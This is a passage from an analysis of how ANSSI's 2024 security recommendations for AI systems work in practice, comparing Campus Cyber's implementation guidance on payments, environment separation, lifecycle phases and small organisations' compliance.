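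Campus Cyber's suggested fallback for organisations that can't follow R9 fully, validation by a high-level committee, is less convincing. A committee that meets once a month can't approve each payment. It could approve a type of payment in advance, but then the AI would make the individual payments alone, which R9 forbids. An organisation that uses this fallback should at least cap the amounts and limit payments to known recipients.

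Some of Campus Cyber's proposed tasks go further than ANSSI's recommendations. To keep AI-generated code out of critical modules (R31), Campus Cyber proposes "AI licences" for developers, which the head of security approves only after training. It would block these licences for anyone working on a critical project. This rule is easy to enforce, but it also stops those developers from using AI for harmless work such as documentation.

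### How well the three phases fit

*Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), by a working group of Campus Cyber and the French AI association Hub France IA, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. The group considered the three phases in ANSSI's guide relevant but too coarse for this, and chose a seven-phase model from the OECD instead.

It also pointed out that ANSSI's guidance has no phase for taking a system out of service. When the ministry replaces its assistant, the old vector database still contains text from its files, the logs still contain employees' questions, and the service account may still have access to the file store. The ministry should add a final step to delete or archive the data and close the accounts.

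Campus Cyber and Hub France IA write that the 35 recommendations very often apply to predictive AI, such as a fraud detector, as well as to generative AI. That seems right for the recommendations on hosting, access rights and data integrity, but a limit on the length of answers is of little use for a fraud detector.

The comparison with the OECD model places testing in ANSSI's training phase, but R23 and R24, which cover testing, are in the deployment phase. A team that relied on the comparison could test the model alone, before connecting it to a mail server, and miss attacks that depend on that connection.

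### Evidence from large organisations

Campus Cyber's implementation guide gives the most direct evidence of how ANSSI's recommendations work in practice. On R12, the separation of environments, it reports that all contributors had difficulty getting access to GPUs in their organisations, and that the chips cost too much to give each environment its own machines. All of them also had trouble physically separating storage. On R17, the group warns that the measures against side channels are complex and expensive.

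The contributors were a small group with a particular interest in AI security, so their experience doesn't show how many organisations follow the guide or whether those that do have fewer incidents. It is still informative about cost, because if companies the size of EDF and BNP Paribas struggle to separate their GPUs, most others will too.

Campus Cyber's suggested substitutes for separate machines, differential privacy and rented cloud GPUs, are also weak. Differential privacy can reduce what a model reveals about a person, but it doesn't stop an intruder moving from a test server to a production server. Rented GPUs can provide the separation, but the training data then goes off-site, so the choice of host matters again. An organisation that has to share GPUs would do better to keep networks, accounts and storage separate, and never run test and production work on the same machine at the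 same time.

### Small organisations

Member of parliament Virginie Duby-Muller warned during the NIS2 debate that protection must not suffocate small firms and municipalities, according to Boursorama. ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, has promised time to adapt, with explanation before penalties and full compliance by the end of 2028. Small suppliers that the law doesn't cover may still be affected, because customers that must secure their supply chains will probably pass some requirements on in contracts.

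The 35 recommendations in the 2024 guide are flexible because ANSSI lets the measures depend on the risk analysis. For example, a twelve-person design studio that buys a finished assistant has no model to train or deployment chain to secure, and has little need for a PASSI audit. It can go through the questions in R2 in an afternoon, turn off automatic sending, check what the assistant is allowed to open and keep confidential material out of it.

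The flexibility helps an accounting firm of the same size much less, because nearly all its work involves clients' financial data, which R34 forbids it to put into public AI services. Campus Cyber suggests blocking such services and offering a similar model in-house, but twelve accountants are unlikely to run one well, and most of the other recommendations would then apply again. The firm could pay for an assistant on a qualified host, if it finds one it can afford, or limit AI to work without client data, such as drafting a newsletter. Using an ordinary cloud assistant, even under a good contract, would depart from R34. If the firm chooses to do so, it should record its reasons, check what its professional rules and data protection law allow, and start with the least sensitive client files.
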